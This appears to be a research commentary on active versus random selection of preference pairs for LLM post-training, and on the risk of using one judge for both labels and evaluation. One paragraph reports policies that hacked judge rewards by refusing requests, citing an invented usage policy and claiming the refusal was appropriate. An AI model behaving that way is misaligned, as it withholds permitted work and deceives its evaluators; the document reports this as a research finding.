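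On UltraFeedback with GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection. The rates were 58.1% and 51.6% with GPT-5-mini, and 53.4% and 49.1% with GPT-5-nano. Benchmark scores all changed by at most 0.4 points. So active selection left the policy about as good as before training, while random selection improved it slightly. Random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons with GPT-5-family judges, which is a worse result for active selection than the "negligible improvements" in the paper's summary.

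### When one judge both labels and grades

Oh and colleagues write in their method description that a separate judge evaluates the policies, but in their experiments each win rate comes from the same judge that supplied the labels.

That can hide over-optimization. Suppose training lowers the true quality of the policy's responses by 0.5, but the judge overrates the new responses by 2 more than the old ones. The judge's score rises by 1.5, so under Bradley–Terry the new policy wins 82% of its comparisons with the old one. A second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's would score the new policy 0.5 lower than the old one, giving it a win rate of 38%.

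Using the same judge for training and evaluation also affects the comparison between selection methods, because a method gets a higher win rate if its policy learns the judge's mistakes faster. Qwen3 with DeBERTa might be a mild case of this, since random selection won slightly more often there but lost 3.3 points more on the benchmarks.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on judges that did not use active selection. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled data for training smaller judges. Policies then trained against the small judges, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results. When the small judge gave its score without reasoning first, the policy over-optimized in the usual way, and only the scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed it.

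On a fixed test set, small judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only a little more often than those that did not, yet policies trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The policies got these scores by learning to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

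A second judge helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses, and language models seem to share quite a few. Benchmarks with known answers are less exposed to this problem, which is a good reason to report them, as Oh and colleagues do. But their benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it gives to the listed answers, not by what it writes, so a policy could do well on them and still give poor or even empty replies. Reading a sample of the responses, as Oh and colleagues also did, is an easy way to catch that.

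### Twenty times the computing time

One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long. Active selection takes longer because it generates a larger pool of candidates and calculates entropies and reward gaps.

The ratio would look better in many projects if it included the time and cost of labelling, which were small here because the judges were models. If people label the pairs, an extra three minutes on one graphics processor could cost less than a few labels. But the extra computation is only worthwhile if it reduces the number of labels needed, and in most of these experiments it didn't.

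### Do the two results conflict?

Oh and colleagues list three limits of their study: they tested one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with two sources of prompts. The first matters most because their method is unusual in selecting pairs with a large predicted gap. Zhao and Jun's method, for example, stops selecting a pair once its winner is clear. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, describe the findings on this choice as contradictory, with some studies favouring large gaps and others small ones. Large gaps worked very well with DPO in ActiveUltraFeedback, but its responses came from thirty models of very different quality, and two answers from a single policy will rarely differ that much.

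Since the rule is nearly the same as Muldrew and colleagues', the difference between the two studies must lie elsewhere. There are several candidates:

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | 0.8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Tasks | Film reviews and summaries | General dialogue and instructions |
| Labels when evaluated | 128 to 768 | Probably about 10,000 |
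| Training | Restarts after each batch of labels | Continues throughout |
| Runs per setting | 9 | 3 |

(The figure of 10,000 assumes that each of the 625 steps used 64 pairs and that each pair served for four updates.)

Restarting is probably not the explanation. Muldrew and colleagues also ran a small online version on the film reviews, with one update per batch and three seeds. The certainty rule still did significantly better than random selection.

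Oh and colleagues explain their results by arguing that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, so almost any of their responses make useful training pairs. That fits the GPT-5 results on Qwen2.5-7B, where there was little to gain from either method. It fits less well where random selection made a lot of progress and active selection didn't, as with Qwen3 and GPT-5-mini (85.1% against 66.4%). There the policy had plenty of room to improve, and the active rule seems to have picked less useful pairs.

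Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *ActiveDPO*. They tested Muldrew and colleagues' method, changing only how each batch of 50 pairs was selected. It performed well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B, although it had done well with Llama in the first round. They suggest that a large predicted gap is often wrong while the implicit reward is still poor, but is mostly correct later, when the policy gains little from confirming it. The earlier example showed this as a drop in average weight from 0.50 to 0.14. If they are right, the rule should help most with a few hundred labels and could do harm with thousands.

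Muldrew and colleagues' win rates support this on one task but not the other. As the number of labels increased, the certainty rule's lead shrank from six points to two on film reviews but grew from one to four on summaries. Summaries are the harder task, and the most labels they used may have been too few for the effect to show there.

Lin and colleagues also found that which comparisons work best depends on the policy. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate halves of a dataset, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. Their selection rule therefore picks pairs that would change the policy's weights in directions that earlier labels hadn't covered. It gave the highest average reward across their models and datasets, which suggests that Oh and colleagues' result shouldn't be extended to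 active selection in general.

But here too, a single reward model provided both the labels and the scores. For one of the two datasets, it was the same DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge, which made a deteriorating Qwen3 policy look almost unbeatable.

Both studies can be right, because the same rule can help small models at a few hundred labels and not help larger ones at several thousand. But neither study tested the other's conditions. Evaluating Oh and colleagues' policies after the first few hundred labels, with a judge that supplied none of those labels, would show whether newer models also get the early gain.
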